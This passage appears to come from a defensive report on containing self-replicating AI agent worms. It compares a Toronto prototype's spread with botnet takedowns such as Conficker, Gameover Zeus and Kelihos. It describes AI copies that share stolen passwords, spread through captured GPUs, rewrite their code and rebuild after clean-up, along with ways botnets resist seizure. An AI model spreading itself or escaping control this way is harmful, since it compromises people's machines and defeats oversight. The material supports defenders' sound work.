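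### Could an outbreak be too small to grow?

In the classical models, the initial reproduction number doesn't depend on how many machines are infected. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines what happens if AI agents become better at hacking when more of them work together.

The analysis begins with agents that work alone. In each time interval, an agent succeeds with probability q and, if it does, adds κ new agents on average. Defenders and other causes remove a share μ of the existing agents. The population grows if κq is greater than μ, which is the usual threshold in different symbols. If a success adds two agents and 10% are lost per interval, the population shrinks only when fewer than 5% of attempts succeed. If defenders raise the losses to 50%, that threshold rises to 25%.

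Crawley and Tanaka then let the chance of success rise with the number of cooperating agents. This can create a critical population size, above which the population grows and below which it shrinks. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect and find it in species whose members depend on one another to survive. If an AI worm behaved this way, defenders would only need to push the number of copies below the critical size, and the rest would then decline at the existing removal rate.

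The paper presents this as a toy theory. It assumes that targets don't run out, that the share of agents lost stays the same as the population grows, and that one joint success lets the whole population expand in proportion to its size. Real defenders would probably notice a larger outbreak more easily, which would raise the share lost.

The Toronto accident is a reason not to rely on a critical size. The copies had helped each other by sharing administrator passwords, but the one copy that survived the clean-up still had those passwords and restarted the outbreak alone. Reducing the population weakens it only if the surviving copies also lose what the larger population learned, so defenders would have to change stolen passwords as well as remove copies.

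### The machines that run the model

The classical models usually give every infected machine the same infection rate. But in the Toronto design, an infected camera or office server without a GPU depends on an infected GPU machine to run the model. Suppose one GPU machine runs the model for ten weaker devices. Disconnecting a weaker device stops only that device from attacking, but disconnecting the GPU machine could stop all 11. The ten devices would still be infected, but they couldn't work out new attacks until they reached another copy of the model.

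Cleaning GPU machines first might therefore do the most to contain such a worm. The worm's computing power shrinks if each GPU machine it holds leads, on average, to the capture of fewer than one other GPU machine before defenders clean it. Its attacks through weaker devices then slow down, even if nobody cleans those devices.

Setting up the model is also harder for the worm than copying its other software. In the separate test on real GPU machines, the researchers gave the agent administrator passwords, so it didn't have to break in. It launched an ordinary copy in 30 of 32 trials, but it launched one with its own working model in only 22. Some infected GPU machines would therefore use the worm's computing power without adding any.

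When a few machines cause most of the infections, the average reproduction number can be misleading. Suppose one infected machine in ten infects 15 others and the rest infect none. The reproduction number is 1.5, but nine out of ten outbreaks that start from a single random machine would end immediately. Defenders who cleaned machines at random would usually pick one that wasn't spreading anything. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that a few agents did most of the spreading, though its agents passed on text and did not depend on captured GPUs.

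Cleaning GPU machines first would not be enough to eradicate the worm. The Toronto worm is designed to redirect requests when a GPU machine goes offline, so removing one of many would only slow it. Defenders would also have to clean the weaker devices, which could resume their attacks if the worm captured another GPU machine. If more consumer devices become able to run language models, as CleverHans Lab expects, fewer infected machines would depend on others, and removing any one GPU machine would slow the worm less.

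The published tests did not try this defence. In the main Toronto runs, the GPUs were outside the test network, so disconnecting a captured "GPU machine" would not have reduced the worm's computing power. Every copy's requests travelled back through earlier copies to the machine where the outbreak began, and only that machine contacted the GPUs. Disconnecting it would have cut every copy off from the model, so the test network had a single point of failure that the worm's design may not have.

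## What did seizing control servers and domains achieve against botnets?

Like the Toronto test network, many botnets have a single point of failure, because infected machines must reach the server that sends them commands. Defenders have been seizing those servers, and the domain names that lead to them, for almost 20 years. They have often taken control from the operators quickly, but most of the machines stayed infected and many of the operators came back.

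### How a sinkhole works

Computers on the internet reach one another by numeric address, and the domain name system translates names such as example.com into those addresses. Botnet operators often put a domain name in their malware instead of an address, so they can move to a new server without updating every infected machine. They rent the name from a company called a registrar. A registry keeps the master list of all names with the same ending, such as .com.

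Defenders can use this arrangement to take over a botnet:

1. Researchers study a copy of the malware and find the name it contacts.
2. A court orders the registry or registrar to hand over the name, or the company does so voluntarily. If nobody owns the name yet, defenders can simply register it.
3. The registry changes its records so that the name leads to the defenders' server, the sinkhole.
4. Infected machines look up the name as usual, receive the new address and contact the sinkhole. It sends them no orders, but it records the time and the address each contact came from.
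5. Defenders send these records to internet providers, who can work out which customer was using an address at that time and warn them.

Internet providers sometimes redirect the traffic themselves. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, used this method in December 2024 against BadBox, malware pre-installed on cheap Android devices. Security Affairs' *German agency BSI sinkholed a botnet of 30,000 devices infected with BadBox* reports that the office cut off up to 30,000 devices in Germany from their controllers.

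A sinkhole doesn't remove malware from infected machines. It also gives only a rough count of them, as Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) explain in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. A German household's IP address typically changed every 24 hours, so one infected PC could appear as seven in a week's records, while a Dutch household could keep the same address for months. The count can also be too low, because several infected machines behind one router look like one.

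### Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. A third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then, the worm's creators had released a version that also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, which made it hard to remove.

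Each infected machine generated 250 new domain names a day and tried to contact them. The operators needed to register only one to send orders or new software, while defenders had to block all 250. But the names followed a fixed rule, so once researchers had worked it out, they could calculate each day's names in advance.

In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, several registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, formed the Conficker Working Group. Its members registered or blocked Conficker's domain names before the operators could use them, and sent much of the traffic to sinkholes. The names had eight different endings, so many registries had to cooperate. ICANN (2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

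After the group made small mistakes twice in March, the operators regained contact with part of the botnet and installed a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than a hundred top-level domains. If the group blocked 99% of them, 500 would still be open each day, compared with two or three when there were only 250 names to block. Machines running the new version could also pass updates directly to each other.

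On April 9, machines with this version installed a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Almost a million people bought it. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme, which had taken in $72 million.

Apart from these lapses, the working group kept the operators from reaching most of the botnet, and the operators eventually abandoned it. The huge attack many people had feared never came. The group greatly reduced the damage the botnet could do, but it didn't contain the worm. Conficker kept spreading for almost two years and peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, because each copy searched for new victims without instructions from the operators.

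Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole records to follow Conficker in 62 countries until September 2014. They suggest that it stopped growing because it ran out of unprotected machines. Infections then fell by a fairly constant percentage each week, equivalent to 37% a year in the median country. The yearly decline ranged from about 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. Estimates from around the peak put infections at more than five million computers. A fall of 37% a year would have left just under 900,000 by September 2014, close to the "nearly a million" that Asghari and colleagues report. At that rate, it would take about another 30 years for a million infections to fall to one.

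The 37% is the net result of some machines being cleaned or replaced and others catching the worm, so owners probably removed infections somewhat faster than that. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught Conficker again soon after cleaning their machines.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help providers warn customers and clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there than elsewhere. The centres clearly didn't produce the rapid clean-up their founders wanted, but the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Only a handful of countries had such centres, and much of Germany's response to Conficker came before its centre opened in 2010.

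Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers ignored Conficker infections because the takedown had left the botnet's operators unable to use them. That was a mistake, since the infected machines were also open to other malware. In sinkhole records from late 2014, 15% of the addresses infected with a newer botnet, Gameover Zeus, also appeared in Conficker's records. That share is uncertain because machines' addresses change, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%.

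Differences between countries came more from how people used and maintained their computers. At the peak, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had about five and a half times as many infections per vulnerable computer as countries with low rates, after allowing for their general level of technology. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates. In many countries, Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of the Windows versions it infected, so owners of infected computers seem to have been slower than average to replace them. Nearly seven years after the worm appeared, more than 700,000 addresses were still contacting Conficker's domain names, according to DomainTools.

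### The name that stopped WannaCry

In May 2017, a single domain name stopped most of the WannaCry outbreak. When a copy of the worm started on a new machine, it first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address. It quit if it got an answer, and otherwise began encrypting files and looking for other victims.

On May 12, 2017, the day the WannaCry outbreak began, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins found an unregistered domain name in the worm's code and bought it for about $11. He meant to set up a sinkhole and count the infections, and only learned afterwards that he had stopped the worm. Registering the domain cut the infection rate, K in the equations for worm growth, to zero for every copy that could reach his server, even on unpatched machines.

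WannaCry's developers have never explained the check. A common theory is that it was a badly made test for whether a researcher was running the program in a laboratory. The developers left the domain name available for anyone to buy, and defenders can't count on others making the same mistake.

Registering the domain couldn't recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, or protect machines that couldn't reach it. Hutchins and his colleagues also had to keep the domain's server running while attackers used Mirai botnets to try to knock it offline. Other versions of the worm followed, and in August 2018 one of them halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

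### TrickBot and Operation Endgame

TrickBot began in 2016 as malware for stealing bank logins, and its operators later gave ransomware gangs access to infected networks. By October 2020, it had infected more than a million devices, according to Microsoft. That month, Microsoft and a financial industry group obtained an order from a federal court in Virginia, partly by arguing that the operators were misusing Microsoft's copyrighted code. The order let them disable the IP addresses of TrickBot's control servers, so a new domain name would not have helped the operators.

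Microsoft first targeted 69 of the botnet's servers and got 62 switched off. The operators set up 59 more, and Microsoft's partners disabled 58 of them. By October 18, six days after Microsoft announced the operation, 120 of the 128 known servers (94%) were down. US Cyber Command, part of the American military, reportedly carried out a separate operation against the botnet in the same period.

The 94% is a share of servers and doesn't measure how many computers the operators could still control. They soon resumed their attacks, and in 2021 security companies again ranked TrickBot among the most common malware. The gang abandoned it in early 2022, after moving to other malware and after US prosecutors had charged several suspected members. But Microsoft's immediate aim was to protect the November 2020 US election from ransomware, and even a few weeks of disruption helped.

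In May 2024, European and North American police began Operation Endgame, which attacked several criminal networks at once. It mainly targeted droppers, malware that gets into a computer and installs other malware, often for a paying customer. If police close only one dropper network, its customers can move to another. Europol, which coordinated the operation, announced that police had arrested four people, shut down or disrupted more than 100 servers and taken control of over 2,000 domain names. In May 2025, police took down about 300 more servers and issued arrest warrants for 20 people, and in November 2025 they took down more than 1,000 servers.

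Some of these networks returned. Researchers saw Bumblebee, targeted in May 2024, in a new campaign that October. DanaBot, targeted in May 2025, reappeared that November. The interruptions lasted five or six months at most, since the malware may have been active before anyone noticed.

Police have sometimes removed malware as well as seizing servers, as they did with Emotet and QakBot. Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* that in November 2026 US authorities seized domain names used by Gootloader and removed the malware from more than 100 servers. The authorities blamed Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims.

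### Botnets of home devices

BadBox 2.0, the successor to the malware that Germany had acted against, built a botnet mainly from cheap Android television boxes. Manufacturers or suppliers often sold these devices with the malware already installed, so a factory reset may not remove it.

In March 2025, nearly 500,000 devices were contacting sinkholes run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group. HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025) says this was almost half of the devices the company thought were infected. HUMAN Security later raised the number in the sinkholes to more than a million, but by then Google estimated that the botnet had over ten million devices. If both later figures are right, the sinkholes had reached only about a tenth of the botnet.

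HUMAN Security also tried to cut off the operators' income by blocking their fraudulent advertising traffic. When the operators changed methods, the company blocked the traffic again, and they eventually gave up ad fraud. The company considered this the most effective approach because the operators lived in countries without extradition treaties. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells protection against such fraud, but the argument is reasonable where police can't make arrests.

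In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), Google sued 25 unnamed defendants for computer intrusion and racketeering without knowing who the operators were. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued a temporary order on May 30 and a preliminary injunction on June 27. It ordered registries to transfer the listed domains to Google's control, normally within three business days. Google could also ask hosting companies to block traffic and preserve evidence, and the court barred those companies from warning the operators beforehand. Google had to return to court to add new domains. The court's findings include the figure of ten million devices, which came from Google's filings and was not contested by any defendant.

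Google announced the lawsuit on July 17, 2025 (*We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet*). The injunction doesn't seem to have shut down the botnet. In January 2026, the operators of a rival botnet, Kimwolf, shared a screenshot they said came from BadBox 2.0's control panel. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the FBI and Google were still looking for BadBox 2.0's operators.

Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices by then, mostly unofficial Android TV boxes. It grew out of Aisuru, a botnet that had appeared in late 2024 and overwhelmed online services with record amounts of traffic. Home routers normally keep out worms that scan for victims, but Kimwolf could infect badly secured devices behind them. On January 2, 2026, the security company Synthient publicly disclosed the weakness that made this possible. Krebs on Security reports that the disclosure slowed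 Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices.

Defenders first targeted the control servers of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets. The network company Lumen stopped traffic to more than 550 of these servers over four months. Both botnets were still attacking targets in March 2026, although a blog post by the security vendor FastNetMon, *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026), had suggested in January that they might not last much longer.

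On March 19, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). US investigators seized domain names and virtual servers under warrant, while police in Canada and Germany targeted suspected operators. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man accused of running Kimwolf, and he was later sent to the United States for trial.

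Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* records the effects of the seizure in unusual detail because the security company had been monitoring the commands sent to Aisuru's machines. Attack commands fell from 686 on the last day before the seizure to zero overnight, and Bitsight saw no more until April 15. After that, it counted an average of 521 a day, down from 1,559 in the three weeks before the seizure, with repeated outages lasting several days.

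Bitsight is probably right to attribute the two-thirds drop to the takedown, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Attack numbers had varied widely, with a peak of 3,131 on March 3, and the last day's total was already less than half the three-week average. Seizing the servers also cut off Bitsight's view of the botnet, so it could have missed commands sent another way. And a count of commands doesn't measure how many devices remained infected.

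In the week of March 24, Aisuru's operators tried 123 new server addresses. They later settled for roughly one active server at a time, sometimes keeping it for a month. The smaller operation seems to have attracted less attention from defenders, who might have reduced it further by continuing to take down its servers. Bitsight saw no new attack commands when it published its findings in mid-2026, but the operators had begun searching for more devices to infect.

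Kimwolf also came back in a version built to resist seizure. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that this version had been active since February, so it can't have been a response to the March operation. Nobody has established whether the original operators built it.

In July 2026, the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, a commercial service that routed customers' internet traffic through more than two million home devices. Its software came hidden in cheap televisions, streaming boxes and unofficial apps. According to Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, investigators seized hundreds of domain names and Google disabled the accounts NetNut used to send commands. NetNut's main commercial website stayed online for a while, possibly because its domain had a different registrar and jurisdiction.

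Google said the operation against NetNut cut the number of devices available to the proxy service by millions. It also warned that such services can rebuild by reselling access to one another's networks. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* notes that IPIDEA, which Google had disrupted in January, had been doing this for months.

| Operation | What defenders took over | Immediate result | What happened later |
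|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Thousands of new domain names a day | Operators lost most of the botnet | Spread until about the end of 2010; nearly a million machines infected in 2014 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | One unregistered name | Most copies stopped spreading | Other versions caused further outbreaks |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Control servers | 120 of 128 known servers shut down | Widespread again in 2021 |
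| Operation Endgame, May 2024 | Over 100 servers and 2,000 names | Several dropper networks interrupted | Bumblebee active again by October |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | Domain names | Over a million devices sent to sinkholes | Operators still at large in January 2026 |
| Aisuru, March 2026 | Domain names and servers | Observed attack commands fell to zero | About a third of the earlier rate from mid-April |

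### Worms that need no orders

Seizing a control server lowers a botnet's reproduction number only if the malware needs that server to spread. In late June 2026, three months after the seizure, Aisuru's operators began sending commands through infected devices to scan their local networks. Losing the control servers would interrupt that scanning. Conficker's copies searched for new targets on their own and continued after defenders had cut them off, and an AI worm like the one in Toronto would probably do the same.

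An operator who lost contact with an AI worm could no longer send a new version, choose a hospital as the next target or sell access to the infected machines. Cutting off the operator would help little if the worm's original instructions were to destroy or encrypt whatever it found.

Defenders might also lose their best way to count infections. They could track Conficker for six years because infected machines kept trying to contact domain names that defenders owned. A worm that contacted no fixed domain name would leave them without those records, and internet providers without a list of customers to warn. Defenders would have to find infected machines by examining network traffic or the machines themselves.

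Some AI worms might still depend on something a court or company could cut off, such as downloads from a public model library or a server that connects machines behind home routers. An operator seeking money would need a way to collect it, and HUMAN Security's work against BadBox 2.0 suggests that disrupting that income can make a scheme not worth running. But someone who released a worm only to cause damage would have no income to disrupt.

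Courts would also have to move quickly. The BadBox 2.0 injunction gave registries three business days to transfer a domain name. A worm that doubled every two days would nearly triple in three days, or grow almost sixfold in five days if a weekend intervened. Defenders could prepare some of the legal papers in advance, but they would still have to find out which domains or servers the worm used.

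Once Conficker's operators had gone and most vulnerable machines were already infected, victims could leave the worm in place for years with little immediate harm to others. Neglected copies of an AI worm could be more dangerous, because they could keep trying new attacks on machines that earlier attacks had failed to infect.

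## How were botnets without a central server fought?

In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass orders to one another, so police can't cut off the operators by seizing one control server. Defenders have still taken over several, mostly by joining the network and changing which machines its members talk to. Peer-to-peer botnets are the closest historical match to an AI worm with no central point of control, although human operators ran all of them.

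### How the machines stay in touch

Each infected machine keeps a peer list, which contains the addresses of some of the others. It periodically contacts machines on the list to check for new orders and collect more addresses. The operator sends an order to a few machines, and it spreads from machine to machine.

Machines behind home routers usually have to start any connection to the outside themselves. In Kelihos, a spam botnet, about 10% of the infected machines had public addresses and relayed orders. The other 90% had to check in with these relays regularly, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2017).

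Defenders can study a copy of the malware, learn how the infected machines communicate, and add a computer of their own that communicates the same way. They usually can't give orders, because most operators sign theirs with a secret key and infected machines ignore any order without a valid signature. But Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) point out in their survey, *SoK: P2PWNED*, that the machines have no reliable way to tell whether a new contact is really infected. Checking would require a central authority, which a peer-to-peer botnet doesn't have. Infected machines therefore have to cooperate with contacts they can't verify, which gave defenders a way to act against the botnet when there was no server to seize.

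### Counting machines from inside

Rossow and colleagues measured the peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012 in two ways. They asked infected machines for their peer lists, then asked the machines on those lists for theirs, and so on. They also put their own computer on as many peer lists as they could and waited for infected machines to contact it. The table shows what each method found in 24 hours.

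| Botnet | Addresses found by asking for peer lists | Addresses that contacted the researchers' computer |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (four networks) | 1.15 million | 1.40 million |
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 |
| Zeus, peer-to-peer version | 63,976 | 193,495 |
| Kelihos, version 3 | 15,017 | Not measured |

For Sality, asking bots for their peer lists found one address for every 41 that the other method found. Most botnets' peer lists leave out machines that can't accept connections, such as those behind home routers. ZeroAccess's lists included them, so the two methods' counts for it are much closer.

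Even the larger figures count addresses, not machines. Zeus gave each infected machine a permanent identifier, which showed that the 193,495 addresses belonged to roughly 140,000 machines. The botnet also changed during the measurement, with up to 25,000 new infections a day.

### Which botnets could defenders take over?

Defenders sinkhole a peer-to-peer botnet by replacing the entries in its peer lists with the addresses of their own servers, until the infected machines have no other addresses to contact. They can also split the network into pieces that can't communicate with one another. Rossow and colleagues regard that as a last resort, because defenders then also lose track of the infected machines and can't help their owners clean them.

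The team tested its methods on small parts of the live botnets without attempting a full takeover. Kelihos and ZeroAccess were vulnerable to sinkholing, and researchers had already sinkholed two earlier versions of Kelihos. Zeus and Sality were highly resilient. For Zeus, the team concluded that defenders would have to work with several domain registries as well as attack the peer-to-peer network, because machines that lost contact could use domain names to reconnect. The team found no good way to isolate Sality's machines from one another, and Sality had by then been running for almost five years.

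Rossow and colleagues considered ZeroAccess fairly easy to sinkhole, even though it had been active since 2009. They also found that every real peer-to-peer botnet was vulnerable to at least one of the methods they studied, but warned that attacking a network of millions of machines might require a lot of resources for a long time.

### ZeroAccess: cutting off the income

ZeroAccess hijacked people's search results and generated fake clicks on advertisements. It had infected about two million computers by late 2013, and more than 800,000 were active on any given day, according to Microsoft (2013). The company put the cost to advertisers at $2.7 million a month. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, a later study, estimated a similar cost of about $100,000 a day.

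In December 2013, Microsoft and European police acted against the servers behind the fraud. A federal court in Texas let Microsoft block traffic between computers in the United States and 18 internet addresses, and Microsoft also took control of 49 domain names. Police in five European countries carried out searches and seizures against the servers at the 18 addresses. Microsoft said it didn't expect to eliminate the botnet.

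The peer-to-peer network survived the takedown. It was active again from March to July 2014, and in January 2015 it began distributing new instructions for click fraud, SC Magazine reported. By then it had only about 55,000 machines, all from old infections, and researchers had seen no attempt to add more. That is 93% below the 800,000 that had been active daily, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Sophos, a security company, thought the takedown had a lasting effect on the operators.

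Conficker shrank much more slowly after its peak than ZeroAccess did, probably in large part because it was still infecting new machines by itself, while nobody seems to have been adding machines to ZeroAccess. The defenders had not taken down the ZeroAccess network, but they had apparently made it less worthwhile to maintain.

### Gameover Zeus: taking the network and its backup

Gameover Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, appeared in September 2011. It stole bank logins, which criminals used to redirect payments to their own accounts. It also helped distribute Cryptolocker, ransomware that had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimates that Gameover Zeus infected 500,000 to one million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses.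 Rossow and colleagues saw only 140,000 infected machines on one day in 2012, but the botnet may have grown after that, and many infected computers are switched off on any given day.

Microsoft seized the domain names of dozens of ordinary Zeus botnets in March 2012, but this had no effect on the peer-to-peer version, according to Krebs on Security (2014).

The successful takeover began on May 30, 2014. Benedict Addis of the Shadowserver Foundation and Stewart Garrick of Britain's National Crime Agency took part, and Addis and Garrick (2014), in *Botnet Takedowns*, list what different groups did at the same time:

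- Security companies disrupted the peer-to-peer network from inside.
- Registries under US court orders redirected the backup domain names to a sinkhole.
- American internet providers, also under court orders, blocked backup names.
- Police seized servers in 11 countries.

An infected machine that lost its connection to the network could try to reconnect through any of 1,000 domain names, a set that changed every week. If the operators had kept control of some of these names, they could have used them to retake machines. The names had six endings, and a US court could compel the registries for only five of them. The sixth was Russia's .ru, whose registry blocked new registrations of the names. The court's order to American internet providers was a backup in case the registry's block failed.

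Europol and the FBI took turns running the operation, while officers from 11 countries shared information as it came in. Addis and Garrick say mistakes happened, but the participants corrected them quickly.

By July 2014, all or nearly all active infected machines were communicating only with the defenders' server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. Internet providers and owners had cut the number of infected machines by 31% since late May. British authorities used the publicity to get people to install antivirus tools, and the number of addresses in Britain contacting the defenders' server fell by two-thirds, though Addis and Garrick don't say how long this took. These counts include only machines that contacted the server, so they would miss any that the criminals still controlled by another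 route.

The operation also disabled Cryptolocker. It could no longer reach its control servers, and without them it couldn't encrypt files on newly infected computers.

To keep control, the defenders needed new court orders for as long as infected machines remained, because the malware kept generating new domain names every week. In August 2015, 15 months after the takeover, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2015) still required registries to hand over or reserve names. Addis and Garrick had asked what would happen when such orders expired.

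US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet. The defenders took the network away from its operators, but Bogachev was still free in 2017, according to Newser.

### Kelihos: four takeovers and an arrest

Defenders took over Kelihos four times, and its operator, Peter Levashov, rebuilt it after each of the first three. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* describes how he bought new infections and started from scratch. Kelihos had replaced an earlier botnet, Waledac, and appeared three months after researchers took over Waledac.

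In 2012, four groups of researchers took over the botnet without the police. According to Kaspersky, one of the four, they placed computers around the world inside the botnet, and more and more infected machines connected to these computers until the researchers controlled the network. This didn't stop Levashov from building another botnet.

In late March 2017, the FBI learned that Levashov had left Russia and planned to spend several weeks in Spain. Prosecutors asked a federal court in Alaska for permission to disrupt the botnet at the same time as his arrest. The FBI and its partners would join the exchange of peer lists and send infected machines the address of a sinkhole, but no commands. Prosecutors warned in the court filing that the plan would fail unless the defenders also took over the backup domain names, and they asked the court to order two American registries to redirect three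 of them.

Spanish police arrested Levashov in Barcelona, and the takeover began on April 8. Defenders gained control of 100% of the peer-to-peer network, according to *Kelihos.E Botnet* (2017), a report by the Shadowserver Foundation, which ran the sinkholes. In the first five days, 45,983 machines tried to rejoin the network through the sinkholes, using 119,636 different addresses. Levashov later pleaded guilty.

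This time nobody rebuilt Kelihos. The earlier takeovers had also worked technically, so Levashov's arrest was probably the reason. The arrest did less to reduce spam overall, because several of his customers seem to have moved to other botnets. A rival was advertising to them three days after the arrest.

### How far does the comparison go?

The main difference between an AI worm and these botnets could be how it grows. Levashov paid other criminals to install Kelihos, so once he stopped, the number of infected machines was likely to fall as owners cleaned or replaced them. A worm like the one in Toronto looks for victims by itself, so arresting the person who released it wouldn't stop the existing copies from spreading.

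Cutting infected machines off from one another would also achieve less against an AI worm. A Kelihos machine without orders had no new spam to send, and Cryptolocker couldn't encrypt a new victim's files without its servers. A copy of an AI worm that runs its model on the hijacked machine's GPU might be able to choose and attack its next target without contacting a server or other infected machines.

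In the Toronto design, weaker devices would still depend on infected GPU machines. If copies have to find one another on the open internet to share the model, then, like peer-to-peer botnets, they may have to cooperate with machines whose identity they can't check. Defenders who joined the network might then be able to count the infected machines and find the most important GPU machines. They might also stop the weaker devices from working out new attacks by redirecting their requests to a server that never answers.

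None of the published AI worm experiments tested this, and it wouldn't affect a GPU machine that needs no help from other machines. Defenders would also have to understand how the copies communicate, which could be harder than it was with Kelihos if the worm rewrites its own code, as the Toronto prototype sometimes did. But copies that share a model must still be able to process one another's requests, which limits how much that part of the code can change.

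An AI worm that criminals ran for profit would be much more like Gameover Zeus, and defenders could again look for backup channels to seize, income to cut off and a person to arrest.

Defenders would be short of time in either case. They took over Gameover Zeus after it had been running for two years and eight months, and the last version of Kelihos after almost four years. Even the second Kelihos takeover came six months after the first. Defenders would have far less time against a worm that doubled every two days, because they would have to learn how its copies communicate, obtain court orders and get their own servers into the network while it was still small.

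## Could infected machines be found and cleaned fast enough?

Machines infected by an AI worm would keep attacking others even if defenders cut the worm off from whoever released it, so defenders would also have to find those machines and clean or disconnect them. If the outbreak doubled every two days, they would have an average of 2.9 days to do this for each machine. That time starts at infection, so it includes any delay before someone notices.

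### Signs of a hijacked GPU

Running a language model takes a lot of electricity and GPU memory. If a worm kept a 300-watt graphics card busy all day, the card would use 7.2 kilowatt-hours, about a quarter of what an average American household uses in a day. The owner might hear the fans or have trouble running games. The extra electricity would also appear on a bill, but probably weeks too late to help contain the worm.

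Downloading the model is a weaker sign of infection, because the 13.5 GB file for a 27-billion-weight model is smaller than many new games and would look ordinary on a gaming PC. Uploading the file to another home would stand out more. Neither sign would expose the Toronto worm on the many machines that don't run the model.

The closest precedent is cryptocurrency-mining malware, which uses stolen computing power to earn coins. Some websites have run mining code in their visitors' browsers. Outguard, a detector that American university researchers published in 2019, identified 97.9% of such websites and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. But Outguard examined web pages, and hijacked GPUs could be harder to detect.

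Even a detector that accurate would raise mostly false alarms early in an outbreak. Suppose it ran on the roughly 13 million gaming PCs with enough memory for the 27-billion-weight model, and a worm had infected 1,000 of them. The detector would find 979 of the infected PCs but also raise about 143,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 147 would be real. With 100,000 infected PCs, about four alarms in ten would be real, but by then the outbreak would be much harder to stop.

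Mining is probably also easier to recognise than inference. A miner repeats the same kind of calculation for days and usually reports to a mining pool, a server that combines the work of many computers and shares out the earnings. Defenders can look for connections to known pools, but an AI worm doesn't need to contact one. Many people also run language models on their own computers, so inference on a home GPU isn't suspicious in itself. Despite the clues that mining leaves, many mining infections must have lasted long enough to make money, because researchers estimated in 2019 that criminals had mined more than 4% of the Monero (a cryptocurrency) then in circulation.

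The Toronto worm's activity on the network was a clearer sign of infection than a busy GPU would be. Guan and colleagues report that infected machines connected back to the worm through unusual ports, the numbered channels that programs use for network connections. The worm also added its own login keys to the machines it captured and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. The team warns that it did not design this prototype to hide, so another worm might not leave these traces.

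Defenders could also look for the worm's many failed attempts and for the requests that infected devices without a GPU send to devices with one. A security camera, for example, has no ordinary reason to contact an AI model. But nobody has run a detector against the Toronto worm, so its detection rate is unknown. A company may have staff who watch for such signs, but a household usually has only its internet provider to do so.

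### Remote removal by police

Police can clean many machines at once if they can send commands to the malware. They have done this, or something close to it, in five large operations since 2021.

| Operation | Infected machines | How defenders reached them |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million identified over nine months | The malware's own update servers |
| QakBot, 2023 | More than 700,000 identified | Botnet traffic redirected through FBI servers |
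| KV botnet, December 2023 | Hundreds of US routers cleaned | Remote commands to the routers |
| Raptor Train, 2024 | More than 200,000 devices in the botnet | The hackers' own control system |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 US computers and networks cleaned | A control server taken over by French police |

Emotet infected computers through email and then installed other criminals' malware on them. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, police outside the United States gained access to Emotet's servers and replaced the malware there with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update, and it cut them off from Emotet's operators.

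German federal police set Emotet to uninstall on April 25, 2021, three months after the takeover, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. They waited so that they could first collect evidence and identify the victims. By mid-April, they had redirected more than 50,000 infected systems to their own servers. The number cleaned may be closer to 50,000 than to 1.6 million, which includes every computer that appeared to be infected at some point between April 2020 and January 2021.

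The QakBot figures need the same caution. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* gives the number of infected computers the FBI identified. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that tens of thousands had been cleaned by the day of the announcement. The FBI's servers told infected computers to download an uninstaller. Neither the Emotet nor the QakBot operation removed other malware already installed through the infection, and both botnets later returned in new versions.

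American investigators had court approval for the QakBot removals. Since December 2016, US federal rules have allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of infected computers across the country. The legal position was less clear for Emotet, where foreign agents replaced the malware with a file that ran on American computers. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted by SearchSecurity, called sending code through a botnet a "thorny topic" and noted that the US court papers stressed that foreign agents, not the FBI, had made the replacement.

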